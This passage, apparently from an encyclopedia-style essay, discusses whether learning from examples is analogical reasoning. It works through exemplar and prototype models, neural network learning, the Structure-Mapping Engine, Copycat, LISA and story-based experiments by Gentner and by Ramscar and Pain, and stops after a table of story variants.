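# Whether learning from examples is reasoning by analogy, and how to test it

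## Generalising from examples and drawing analogies

Generalising means using past experience to deal with something new. A child who has met a few dogs can recognise an unfamiliar animal as a dog, and so can a computer program that has learned from labelled photographs. Drawing an analogy means using one situation to understand another that has the same pattern of relations, as when a student uses what she knows of the solar system to work out something about the atom. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about how close these two abilities are. Some call any step from known examples to a new case reasoning by analogy. Others keep the term for cases where relations are carried over, and some of them hold that this needs special machinery beyond what a system uses to learn from examples. So the claim that a neural network "reasons by analogy" can be nearly trivial or quite bold,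 depending on how the person making it uses the term.

Suppose a program has descriptions of many dogs and cats and is given a description of a new animal with a long snout and a wagging tail. The new description is closer to those of the dogs, so the program outputs "dog". It relies only on how similar the new animal is to the old ones. A student who infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus because planets revolve around the sun cannot rely on overall similarity, because a nucleus is not yellow or hot and is far smaller than a star. The psychologist Dedre Gentner used this comparison, which comes from Ernest Rutherford's early model of the atom, in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) to argue that overall similarity is a poor measure of an analogy. In her arithmetical example, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common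 with 2 than with 200.

### The basic terms

Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, defines categorisation as treating different things as the same. It lets people make inferences about things as well as name them. For example, someone who takes a new object to be an apple can expect it to bruise if dropped. Generalisation is the wider term. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, use it for any flexible use of experience to respond appropriately to something new, whatever the mechanism. In one of their examples, a person bitten by a German shepherd becomes anxious around other large dogs but stays comfortable with the neighbour's chihuahua.

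An attribute is a property of one object, such as being yellow. A relation holds between two or more things, such as revolving around or being larger than. A higher-order relation connects relations to each other, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. In an analogy, the familiar situation is the base (here the solar system) and the new one is the target (the atom). A mapping is the set of correspondences between them, here sun to nucleus and planet to electron. The student can use the mapping to take a statement about the base, swap the names, and get a candidate statement about the target. For example, "the planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus". The new statement may be false, so she still has to check it. Structure mapping is Gentner's theory of which statements people carry over to the target and which they leave behind.

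Under these definitions, surface similarity is resemblance in the attributes of objects, and relational similarity is sameness of the relations between them. Taylor and colleagues use "relational" differently, for transfer along any learned association. For example, a dog that learns that a light goes with a bell, and later that the bell goes with a shock, comes to fear the light. They would call this relational generalisation, although no pattern of relations has moved from one situation to another.

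### Averages and stored examples

Psychologists have two main models of categorisation by resemblance. A prototype model compares the new item with a summary of the category, usually the average of its members. An exemplar model stores the members and compares the new item with each one. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019) describes both models in the same form, with a record of the category, a measure of similarity to it, and a rule that turns similarity into a probability of choosing the category. The models differ in what the record contains and so in how they compute similarity.

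The best-known evidence for prototypes is a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, which Lupyan describes. They took one arrangement of dots as the prototype of each category and made training items by shifting every dot at random. Participants learned to sort these distortions without seeing the prototype. When tested, they classified the prototype more accurately than new distortions, and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had studied. The participants seem to have averaged the examples.

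But stored examples can produce the same effect. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, reanalysed a study in which people learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs by age, education and marital status. The prototypical member of each club never appeared in training, yet people classified it most confidently. An exemplar model that contained no average predicted this. It gave the prototype a probability of 0.865 of being sorted into its own club, against 0.780 for the descriptions that people had studied most often, each of which had one feature typical of the rival club. The prototype had no such features. The model also correctly predicted that people would be surest of having *seen* the descriptions they had studied most often. Lupyan reports that people tend to recognise studied items more accurately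 than the prototype, which also favours exemplars.

In *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, Hampton (2000) argues that most everyday concepts are based on similarity, with two kinds of exception. Some categories, such as triangles, have an explicit definition, so only the defining features count. Others, such as things to take on a camping trip, have members with little in common except that they are good to have when camping. Hampton also points out that a prototype determines what belongs in a category only when combined with a measure of similarity and a threshold for how similar a member must be.

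### The generalised context model, with numbers

The most widely used exemplar model is the generalised context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, extending work by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* (Nosofsky, 1989) describes the model in three steps.

The model places each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are the features people notice. The distance d between two items is the sum of their differences on each feature, with each difference multiplied by an attention weight. The weights add up to 1. (For features that people find hard to separate, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, straight-line distance usually works better than this sum.) Distance then becomes similarity by the formula

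s = exp(−c·d)

where c is sensitivity, or how sharply similarity falls off with distance. Identical items have a similarity of 1. Finally, the probability of putting a new item in a category is that category's share of the summed similarity:

P(dog) = (sum of s over stored dogs) ÷ (sum of s over all stored animals)

The full model also allows for a bias towards one response, which the following example leaves out.

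This example uses two stored dogs and two stored cats, each scored from 0 to 10 for body size and snout length. The new animal is small (3) with a longish snout (6). The table uses c = 1 and gives distances and similarities twice, once with equal attention to both features (0.5 each) and once with most of the attention on the snout (0.2 for size, 0.8 for snout).

| Stored animal | Size | Snout | d, equal attention | s | d, attention on snout | s |
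|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 6 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.1353 | 1.4 | 0.2466 |
| Dog 2 | 8 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.0302 | 2.6 | 0.0743 |
| Cat 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2231 | 2.4 | 0.0907 |
| Cat 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.0821 | 3.4 | 0.0334 |

For Dog 1 under equal attention, the differences are 3 in size and 1 in snout, so d = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0 and s = exp(−2.0) = 0.1353. The dogs' similarities add up to 0.1655 and the cats' to 0.3052, so the probability of "dog" is 0.1655 ÷ 0.4707, or about 0.35, and the model would usually call the animal a cat. With the same stored examples but attention on the snout, the dogs' total is 0.3209 and the cats' is 0.1241, which raises the probability of "dog" to 0.72.

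Raising c to 2 with equal attention lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.35 to about 0.25, because the nearest neighbour, Cat 1, now counts for more of the total. A prototype model gives almost the same answer as the exemplar model here. The average dog has size 7 and snout 7.5, the average cat has 2.5 for both, and the same formulas with equal attention and c = 1 give 0.32. With categories this compact, it would be hard to tell from the answers alone which model someone was using.

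The attention weights matter a good deal to the argument over analogy because they make similarity depend on the task. *The generalized context model* (2012), a book chapter, uses an example from Medin and Schaffer: people and mannequins are very similar in shape but very different in whether they are alive. In 1989, Nosofsky tested the idea with sixteen semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line. He used one group's confusions between the figures to estimate how similar they were, then predicted how other groups would sort them into two categories under four different schemes. The predictions were accurate, but only when he let the attention weights vary between schemes. He also analysed only people who had learned the task fairly well, who made up 41 of the 83 people in the scheme based on angle.

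The curve has the same shape for stimuli more natural than the simple figures used in laboratories. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports that an exponential curve accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in averaged judgements about animals, fruits and vegetables. A bell-shaped curve fits better for figures that people easily confuse, including Nosofsky's semicircles.

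### How a network learns from examples

A connectionist model, or neural network, stores all its lasting knowledge in the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units, and keeps no list of examples. In *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Thomas and McClelland (2025) describe each unit as having a level of activation, often between 0 and 1. A unit multiplies the activation arriving along each connection by that connection's weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function that sets its own activation.

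Learning is error correction. The network produces an output, the training procedure compares it with the correct one, and each weight moves a little in the direction that shrinks the difference. In the simplest version, the delta rule, the change in a weight is

learning rate × (target − output) × activation of the sending unit.

A small example shows why this leads to generalisation. Four input units feed one output unit, which stands for "grey" and whose activation is the sum of its weighted inputs. Presenting an elephant named Clyde turns on input units 1, 2 and 3. All weights start at 0, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trial the output is 0 and the error is 1, so the weights from units 1, 2 and 3 each rise by 0.1. The weight from unit 4 stays at 0 because that unit was off. On the second trial the output is 0.3 and the error is 0.7, so the three weights rise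 to 0.17 and the next output is 0.51. After many trials each of the three weights is close to one third and the output is close to 1.

A second elephant, Elmer, switches on units 1, 2 and 4. The network has never had Elmer as an input, but training on Clyde increased the weights from units 1 and 2, so the output is about 0.67. An animal that switched on only unit 4 would get 0. Similar inputs get similar outputs because they use many of the same connections.

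Clyde and Elmer come from a network that Geoffrey Hinton built in 1981, which was more elaborate than this one. Rogers and McClelland (2003) take Hinton's network as the starting point for their theory in *Semantic Cognition*. After storing the fact that Clyde is grey, the network completed the same fact for Elmer if the two had similar enough patterns, without first classifying Elmer as an elephant. The patterns were distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern of activation over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Ten on-off units can distinguish 1,024 items this way, compared with ten if every item has its own unit.

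Networks with only an input and an output layer can learn a limited range of tasks, and adding a hidden layer between the two extends that range. The delta rule cannot train hidden units directly, because the training examples do not include target values for them. The standard solution, backpropagation, works backwards from the errors at the output. It calculates how much a small change in each weight, including those leading into the hidden layer, would alter the total error, then adjusts the weight to reduce that error. Deep networks, including today's language models, have many hidden layers, whereas the models of the 1980s typically had one.

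A network with hidden layers can learn to represent things as similar because they have similar consequences, even when their inputs are not similar. Rogers and McClelland use a network, originally David Rumelhart's, in which canary, robin, oak and five other living things each have a separate input unit. The input for a canary is therefore no more like the input for a robin than the input for an oak. But the network has to learn that canaries and robins can both fly and both have feathers, and error correction gradually gives the two birds similar patterns in the hidden layers. Hinton's 1986 network learned facts about who was related to whom in two families. Its hidden patterns came to reflect each person's family and generation, which helped it answer correctly about some relationships left out of its training. The network learned about relations, but it did so through similarity between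 patterns, so it is not obvious which side of the dispute the result supports.

### Why familiar cases do not settle it

Gentner's 1983 paper compares our solar system to the atom and also to X12, a star system like ours in the Andromeda galaxy. Suppose a learner has to work out what X12's planets revolve around. A learner that matches objects by appearance can choose the X12 star because it is yellow and medium-sized, like the sun. A learner that matches relations can also choose the star, because it attracts the planets and is more massive than they are. Appearance doesn't help with the atom, because nothing in it is yellow or hot.

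Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that surface and relational similarity often go together in ordinary life, so things that look alike often share useful relations too. This helps learners but makes it hard for researchers to tell which kind of similarity a learner is using. Taylor and colleagues warn against equating a successful judgement with a particular mechanism, because separate memories, a summary formed in advance and a calculation made on the spot can all lead to it. Holding back some of the examples for a test, as machine-learning researchers routinely do, does not remove the difficulty. If looks and relations go together in the training examples, they will also go together in the held-back ones, and a system could score perfectly using either. An observer studying how a learner decides which animal is in danger would learn much more from a mouse chasing a cat than from a cat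 chasing a mouse, because looks and relations then suggest different answers.

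## Choosing what will count as analogy

Suppose a learner has watched many cats chase mice and then sees a mouse chase a cat. If it says the mouse is in danger, it has judged by what the animals look like. If it says the cat is in danger, it has probably judged by who is chasing whom. On a broad definition of analogy, the learner reasons by analogy either way, because it uses past cases to judge a similar new one. On a relational definition, it does so only if it carries over the relation between chaser and chased. On a mechanistic definition, it must also reach its answer by a particular kind of process.

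### Any inference from similar cases

An early version of the broad definition is an account of arguing from examples. Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, imagines someone who wants to prove that Athens would be wrong to fight Thebes. The speaker can point to the war between Thebes and Phocis, which was also a war between neighbours and turned out badly. The known case supports the claim that fighting neighbours is an evil, and that claim covers the new case. The resemblance in this example happens to be a relation, that of being neighbours, but the definition doesn't require that. The known case only has to resemble the new one. (Aristotle called this kind of argument an "example". He used the Greek word *analogia* for proportion, or equality of ratios, which is closer to the relational definition.)

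In *Of the Reason of Animals*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume makes the much more general claim that all our reasoning about matters of fact is "founded on a species of Analogy", in which we expect from a cause whatever we have seen follow from similar causes. Nobody doubts that a piece of iron will be heavy, because it is just like all the other iron they have come across. When the resemblance is weaker, the inference still has some force, "in proportion to the degree of similarity and resemblance". This closely resembles an exemplar model, where stored examples count for less the further they are from the new item.

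Hume treats everyday inference as a kind of analogy, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter says the same of everyday categorisation. In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), he and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander argue that recognising something as a cup means matching it to a concept formed from earlier encounters with cups, and that this is the same process as seeing a deep similarity between two historical events. Michael Ramscar and Helen Pain have also questioned whether theories of analogy and theories of categorisation describe different things. Linguists often use "analogy" broadly too, as when they say that a speaker inflects an unfamiliar verb "by analogy" with similar words in memory.

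The simplest learning system that meets the broad definition is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and gives a new item the label of the closest one. For the small animal with the longish snout in the earlier table, it would output "cat" if attention were spread equally, because Cat 1 is closest at a distance of 1.5. With most of the attention on the snout, it would output "dog", because Dog 1 is then closest at 1.4. The network that learned that Clyde is grey and gave a fairly high output for Elmer also meets the definition.

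On the broad definition, most systems that generalise reason by analogy, but not quite all. A program that calls any animal with a snout score above 5 a dog generalises without comparing the animal to anything. The broad claim therefore has some content, since it implies that a system's answers depend on resemblance to known cases and not on a rule like this one, but it implies nothing about whether the system compares relations. Hofstadter would probably want more than a nearest-neighbour classifier, because a designer picks its features in advance, and he regards finding the right description of a situation as a central part of making an analogy.

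### Structure mapping, worked through

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) defines an analogy as a mapping that carries a known system of relations from the base to the target. Objects correspond because they fill the same roles, and they need not look alike. The paper distinguishes analogy from literal similarity, where both attributes and relations match ("Kool-Aid is like juice"), and from mere appearance, where mainly attributes match ("The road is like a silver ribbon"). An unfamiliar dog usually shares both attributes and many relations with familiar dogs, so recognising it would not count as an analogy in this sense.

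The Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, is a program that implements Gentner's theory. It covers only the mapping stage. Other programs, or people, have to find a suitable base in memory and check whether the resulting inferences are true.

In the paper's main example, the base is a beaker joined to a narrower vial by a pipe, with water flowing from one to the other. The target is a cup of hot coffee joined to an ice cube by a metal bar, with heat flowing along the bar. SME receives both as lists of statements, which are slightly tidied here:

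```
BASE (water flow)
cause( greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)),
       flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe) )
greater(diameter(beaker), diameter(vial))
liquid(water)
flat-top(water)

TARGET (heat flow)
greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice-cube))
flow(coffee, ice-cube, heat, bar)
liquid(coffee)
flat-top(coffee)
```

The base includes a cause for the flow and the target does not. A good analogy should supply it.

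SME first makes local matches, pairing individual statements without checking whether the pairs fit together. Two relations can pair only if they have the same name, so *flow* pairs with *flow* and *greater* with *greater*. Quantities with different names, such as pressure and temperature, can pair if they occupy the same position in two matched relations. Objects also pair by position, so the match between the two *flow* statements pairs beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat and pipe with bar. This run uses the program's rules for literal similarity, which also let attributes match, so water pairs with coffee as well because both are flat-topped liquids. Under the rules for analogy, attributes match only when they are part of a larger relational structure. SME finds 14 local matches here, and some conflict. For example, coffee is paired with both beaker and water.

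SME then merges the local matches into the largest consistent sets. Within a set, each item may have only one partner, and a set that pairs two statements must also pair the things those statements are about. The pressure comparison and the diameter comparison cannot go in the same set, because both pair with the one temperature comparison. The flow match is compatible with either, but SME first merges matches that share a structure in the base, where *cause* connects the flow to the pressure difference. The flow match therefore joins the pressure match. SME ends up with three rival mappings, one based on flow and pressure, one on diameter, and one on appearance.

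Each local match gets a score between 0 and 1. The two *flow* statements get 0.5 for having the same name, 0.4 because their arguments can be paired and 0.3 because they are nested equally deeply. Two pieces of evidence a and b combine as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so the total for *flow* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79. Every match passes 80 per cent of its score down to the matches between its arguments. The pairing of beaker with coffee receives 0.632 from *flow* and 0.570 each from the pressure and diameter matches, which combine to 0.932. Pairs of objects that take part in a lot of matching structure therefore get high scores. Falkenhainer and colleagues use this to implement systematicity, the preference for connected systems of relations over isolated ones. Adults also judge analogies sounder when base and target share such a system.

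The score of a mapping is the sum of its local scores. The totals in the table are those in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*.

| Local match | Flow and pressure | Diameter | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| flow – flow | 0.790 | | |
| greater pressure – greater temperature | 0.650 | | |
| pressure of beaker – temperature of coffee | 0.712 | | |
| pressure of vial – temperature of ice cube | 0.712 | | |
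| greater diameter – greater temperature | | 0.650 | |
| diameter of beaker – temperature of coffee | | 0.712 | |
| diameter of vial – temperature of ice cube | | 0.712 | |
| beaker – coffee | 0.932 | 0.932 | |
| vial – ice cube | 0.932 | 0.932 | |
| water – heat | 0.632 | | |
| pipe – bar | 0.632 | | |
| liquid – liquid | | | 0.790 |
| flat top – flat top | | | 0.790 |
| water – coffee | | | 0.865 |
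| **Total** | **5.99** | **3.94** | **2.44** |

**Candidate inference.** Finally, SME looks for statements in the base that connect to the winning mapping but have no counterpart in the target. It finds *cause*, replaces the base objects with their partners and produces

```
cause( greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice-cube)),
       flow(coffee, ice-cube, heat, bar) )
```

In words, the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. The inference is correct, but SME cannot verify it, and Falkenhainer and colleagues call such inferences surmises. If the target had contained no *flow* statement, SME would have inferred the flow as well and added placeholders for whatever corresponds to the water and the pipe. A nearest-neighbour classifier could not do this, because it can only produce labels it has already stored.

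SME ranks the pressure mapping above the diameter mapping only because the base description contains the word *cause*. The word has no counterpart in the target, so it matches nothing and adds nothing to any score. But without it, the flow match could join the diameter mapping as easily as the pressure mapping. By the same arithmetic, each would total 5.99, and SME would have no basis for choosing pressure and no inference to offer. The person who wrote the description had already put in the knowledge that pressure matters and diameter does not.

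### The dispute over hand-written descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) object to SME on these grounds. They argue that a large part of thinking is high-level perception, their term for turning a mass of raw information into a suitable description, and that a program that starts from hand-written lists of relations skips it. They also reject the defence that a separate module could supply the descriptions, because how we describe a situation depends on what we are comparing it with. In a passage extracted in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, they make the more pointed charge that SME's inputs had just the form the analogy needed in every published example, so its designers must to some extent have written them with that analogy in mind.

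Their alternative is Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to? Copycat begins with little more than the letters and their order. Small pieces of code, called codelets, then build a description. Some detect neighbouring letters that are identical or consecutive in the alphabet, while others add tentative correspondences between strings or a possible rule for the change. The different kinds of codelet run interleaved, in a partly random order, so a tentative correspondence can affect how the program groups the letters. If the program groups the letters as aa, bb and cc and matches these groups to a, b and c, then "replace the last letter with its successor" becomes "replace the last group with its successor", and the answer is aabbdd.

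Copycat can also match relations that are not identical. When it compares abc with cba, "successor" can become "predecessor", which Hofstadter's group calls a slippage. A network of concepts called the Slipnet determines which slippages are possible, and a number called the temperature controls how readily they happen. The temperature starts high and falls as the program settles on an answer. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, which lets Copycat break up its description and start another.

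Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, agree that describing and comparing affect each other, but deny that this makes them inseparable. The respiratory and circulatory systems also depend on each other, yet studying them separately has been very useful. In one example of comparison changing a description, people who saw an ambiguous figure beside one with three prongs said that both had three, while people who saw it beside one with four prongs said that both had four. Forbus and colleagues think a program could do the same by alternating between the two processes. It would make a rough description, compare, use the resulting inferences to look again, and compare once more.

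Their main evidence is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME as one component and works in this alternating way. In one example, PHINEAS is given a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it has no theory of heat. It retrieves a case it can already explain, in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and SME maps one onto the other. PHINEAS then proposes a new process that does for temperature what liquid flow does for pressure. It fills in missing details from its general knowledge and runs a simulation to check that the new process would produce the observed changes. The example contains 88 relational statements, compared with 15 in one of Copycat's standard problems. Forbus and colleagues also point out that other programs compute many of the descriptions PHINEAS uses.

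Forbus and colleagues also make the same charge of hand-coding against Copycat. Its designers chose the 41 possible slippages and set the numbers that control how easily each one happens. Burns's (1995) review of Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* mentions a similar possible criticism, that the designer writes the codelets in advance. Forbus and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle. If abc changes to abd, should Mercury, Venus, Earth change to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter? Given a description of each ordering, SME could match order in the alphabet with distance from the sun, but Copycat could do so only if someone had specified beforehand that one ordering may slip into the other.

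The reply answers the claim that SME can handle only tiny inputs prepared for the occasion. It is less convincing about who describes the inputs, as one of the paper's own examples shows. SME cannot match *louder(Fred, Gina)* with *bigger(Bruno, Peewee)*, because the relations have different names, but it can match the same two facts when they are written as *greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina))* and *greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee))*. The planets puzzle works only if someone has described both orderings in this second style. Forbus and colleagues accept that the result of a comparison depends crucially on the representations, and they prefer to have the program rewrite relations like *louder* into a common form when a match needs it. They had some techniques for this in 1998 and described extending them as a current research goal.

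The charge of hand-coding does not apply directly to systems that learn from examples, because nobody writes out the internal descriptions of a trained network. But someone still chooses the input. A researcher who types "the planet revolves around the sun" has already picked out two objects and named the relation between them. A network that gets an analogy right from sentences like this may have learned a great deal in order to understand them, but it has started much closer to where SME starts than a network that has only a photograph or a film.

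### Role binding and LISA

SME always keeps the beaker and the vial distinct because each has its own place in a written statement. A network of simple units has no such places, which is a problem for explaining how brains handle relations. Suppose a network has one unit for Ann, one for Bob and one for loving. "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" both switch on all three. The active units show who is involved, but the network also needs role binding, which means keeping track of who does what.

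One solution is to have a separate unit for each person in each role, such as Ann-as-lover and Ann-as-loved. This works, but with 1,000 people and 50 two-role relations, the network needs 100,000 units, where 1,100 would be enough to represent the people and the roles separately. More importantly, the unit for Ann-as-lover has nothing in common with the unit for Bob-as-lover, so whatever the network learns about lovers from Ann does not carry over to Bob.

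John Hummel and Keith Holyoak's 1997 model, LISA, uses timing instead. It has separate units for Ann, Bob, the role of lover and the role of loved one. To represent "Ann loves Bob", the units for Ann and lover fire together, and then the units for Bob and loved one fire together. "Bob loves Ann" uses the same four units, but pairs Bob with lover and Ann with loved one. Because the lover unit is the same whoever fills the role, the model can apply its information about lovers to anyone.

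LISA also uses timing to find a mapping. Its role and object units connect to a shared pool of units that stand for features of meaning, such as being an emotion or female. Suppose the base is "Ann loves Bob" and the target is "Carl adores Dora". When Ann and lover fire together, the features of the lover role become active. Those features excite the most similar role in the target, adorer, along with Carl, who fills that role. LISA strengthens the connections between units that are active at the same moment, so Ann becomes linked to Carl and lover to adorer. After the rest of the base has fired, the strongest connections make up the mapping.

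Unlike the basic version of SME, LISA can match relations that are not identical, such as "loves" and "adores", because they share features. The objects' attributes also affect the match. Ann and Dora are both women, so Ann's features partly excite Dora, and this competes with the relational match. Only a few pairs can take turns firing before they begin to overlap, and Hummel and Holyoak connect this limit with how few relations people can think about at once.

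Hummel and Holyoak treat these features as requirements for analogical thinking. In their view, a system needs roles and fillers that stay the same across combinations, a way to bind them temporarily, and a process that constructs a mapping. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) make a similar claim about higher-order human cognition in general, which they think requires structured descriptions with relations and their bindings. They argue against researchers who think distributed representations are sufficient, a group in which they include Rogers and McClelland.

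The mechanistic definition allows neural networks, since LISA is itself built from simple units that excite and inhibit each other. To qualify, a network must have separable representations of roles and fillers, and it can be hard to decide whether it does. With tensor products, for example, a network binds a role to a filler by multiplying their patterns of activation, and it can later recover the filler from the product and the role. Hummel and Holyoak don't regard this as enough, because the pattern for Ann-as-lover no longer contains the pattern for Ann as a distinct part. Other modellers have used this method to build working models of analogy.

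The best reason to care about the mechanism is that it should affect how far an ability extends. A system that can bind any filler to any role should handle people it has never encountered in that role, whereas a system that has learned particular combinations may fail on new ones. But researchers can test for this difference in behaviour directly. Including the mechanism in the definition could also wrongly exclude human analogies. Neuroscientists have not settled how the brain binds roles, and if it turned out to use a method that Hummel and Holyoak reject, few people would conclude that Rutherford had not drawn an analogy between the atom and the solar system.

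### What a system computes and how it does so

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in a 1982 book that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Two calculators that both add are the same at the computational level, but they differ at the algorithmic level if one works in decimal digits and the other in binary.

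Forbus, Gentner and colleagues place structure-mapping theory at the computational level and justify its constraints by the purpose of analogy. One-to-one mapping makes it clear which object to substitute when carrying a statement over from one case to the other, and systematicity favours mappings that are likely to yield useful inferences. SME is one algorithm that satisfies these constraints, but the theory does not depend on it, so the relational definition could be true of a system that works nothing like SME. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) add that both constraints hold across a surprisingly broad range of human thinking, from visual comparison to conceptual change, even though the speed of the process varies.

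A very small network can illustrate this with number analogies like Gentner's "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400". It has three input units, which receive the logarithms of the first three numbers, and one output unit that adds up its weighted inputs. If the weights are −1, +1 and +1, the output is

log 6 − log 3 + log 200 = 0.778 − 0.477 + 2.301 = 2.602,

which is the logarithm of 400. The delta rule can find these weights from a modest number of varied examples. The network then gives the right answer for any positive numbers, including numbers far larger than any in its training. A nearest-neighbour program that had stored the same examples, with no number above 100, could never output 400.

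This network carries a relation, the ratio, from one pair of numbers to another, and does so correctly however different the numbers look. But nothing inside it corresponds to a mapping, and it never compares two descriptions. The wiring fixes the roles, since the first number always arrives at the first unit. Looking at the same three weights, someone who holds the relational definition could say that the network solves these analogies, while someone who holds the mechanistic definition would say that it does arithmetic that happens to give the same answers.

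The network also shows why a claim about what a system computes should state the range of relations it covers. The network handles only ratios. Given "3 is to 5 as 10 is to what?", it outputs 16.7, even if the person asking meant "two more than" and wanted 12. By contrast, a student who understands the comparison between the atom and the solar system can usually manage many other analogies in unrelated subjects. Saying only that a system "maps relations" leaves out whether it can map one relation, every relation in its training, or relations that weren't in its training.

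The mismatch can also go the other way. Under its rules for mere appearance, SME matches attributes and simple relations and ignores higher-order ones. It still has explicit symbols, keeps track of roles and builds a mapping, but the match may rest largely on how things look. So neither this machinery nor relational answers guarantees the other.

The table applies the three definitions to the systems described so far. The answers for the nearest-neighbour classifier and SME follow from their designs, but most of the answers for a trained network depend on evidence.

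| System | Broad: judges a new case by similar known ones | Relational: carries over a pattern of relations | Mechanistic: binds separable roles and fillers, and builds a mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Yes, by design. | No, if its features are attributes. If a designer supplies relations as features, it can group cases by relation, but it still cannot infer a new statement about the target. | No. It only calculates distances. |
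| Structure-Mapping Engine | Yes, once someone supplies a base. | Yes, under its rules for analogy and with suitable descriptions. | Yes, by design. |
| Trained network | Often. To be tested: do its answers follow resemblance to training examples, or a rule? | Open. To be tested: does it follow the relation when appearance points elsewhere, carry a fact to a new situation, and cope with objects it never met in training? | Open. To be tested: does its internal activity keep roles and fillers apart, and does changing that activity change its answers in the way a mapping would predict? |

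## Whether people keep analogy and categorisation apart

Psychologists have often defined analogy as a link between things that belong to different categories. An igloo and a castle are both buildings, so grouping them is ordinary categorisation. A theory is not a building, so talk of a theory's foundations is an analogy. If people mentally keep the two processes apart, a machine that only sorts things into categories is not reasoning by analogy. In the mid-1990s Michael Ramscar and Helen Pain, at the University of Edinburgh, argued that nobody had shown that people keep them apart.

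### A definition that leans on another

Defining analogies as crossing category boundaries works only if we know what puts two things in the same category. Ramscar and Pain (1996) point out in *Can a real distinction be made between cognitive theories of analogy and categorisation?* that psychologists have no accepted account of this. The definition therefore defines one poorly understood process by contrast with another, and Ramscar and Pain call the contrast "a convenient fiction".

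Ramscar and Pain illustrate the problem with a 1991 definition by Catherine Clement and Gentner, in which analogy means using a familiar domain to understand a novel one, by bringing out similarities or predicting new features. They replace "familiar domain" with "stored representation" and "novel domain" with "new representation". The result would serve equally well as a definition of categorisation, which also lets people use what they know to predict the features of something new.

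Ramscar and Pain give good reason to drop the idea that an analogy must cross categories, but the relational definition holds without it. A vague boundary doesn't make a contrast empty, since people can contrast day with night without knowing exactly when dusk ends. Gentner's own theory also hardly depends on the boundary, because a system of relations can carry over between two members of one category, such as two wars.

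### The Karla the hawk stories

Ramscar and Pain also ran an experiment using short stories from a study of memory and analogy, *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993). The stories come in sets that separate resemblance between characters from resemblance between plots. In the story that gives the materials their name, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at Karla, an old hawk, and misses. Karla gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the analogous story, a country fires badly aimed missiles at its neighbour Zerdia, Zerdia offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. Another story keeps the bird and the hunter but changes what leads to what. An eagle gives away her feathers first, and the hunter then kills her with a bolt that carries them.

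In the second of their four experiments, 36 students read 20 original stories mixed with 12 others. A week later they read 20 new stories, each matching one original in a particular way, and wrote down any original that came to mind. Two separate groups saw the stories in pairs and rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. One group rated how sound each match was, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other, and the other group rated how similar the stories were. All the pairs shared simple events, such as an attack or a promise.

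| What else the pair shared | Soundness | Similarity | Reminded of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and causal structure | 4.41 | 4.50 | 56% |
| Causal structure only | 4.16 | 4.09 | 12% |
| Characters only | 2.70 | 3.40 | 53% |
| Neither | 2.58 | 2.88 | 9% |

With both stories in front of them, people judged mainly by causal structure. When they had to think of the earlier story themselves, they relied on the characters, and causal structure made almost no difference. In the fourth experiment, people could use relational structure to choose between possible matches that the experimenters supplied, so they had not simply forgotten the plots.

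### Sorting the stories into categories

Ramscar and Pain argued that Gentner and colleagues had assumed a story and its analogue belong to different categories. If the assumption were correct, people sorting the stories into categories should put the two in different ones. Ramscar and Pain gave ten sets of six stories to each of 20 undergraduates and postgraduates from Edinburgh's artificial intelligence department. The table shows one set in shortened form.

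| Story | What happens | What it shares with the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Mrs Jackson, a teacher, wants a rise. The principal raises his own pay and says the teachers can have nothing. In revenge, she sets fire to his office. | |
| Literal similarity | A professor wants a rise. The provost gives himself one and refuses everybody else. In revenge, she blows up the administration building. | Characters, events and causes |
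| True analogy | A sailor wants shore leave. The captain plans his own holiday and keeps the crew on board. In revenge, the sailor blows up the captain's cabin. | Events and causes |
| Mere appearance | A professor wants a rise, loses patience and burns down the administration building. The provost then raises his own pay and says the fire has used up the rest of the money. | Characters and events |
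| False analogy | A sailor wants shore leave, loses patience and tries to blow up the captain's cabin. The captain then plans his own holiday and keeps the crew on board for repairs. | Events |
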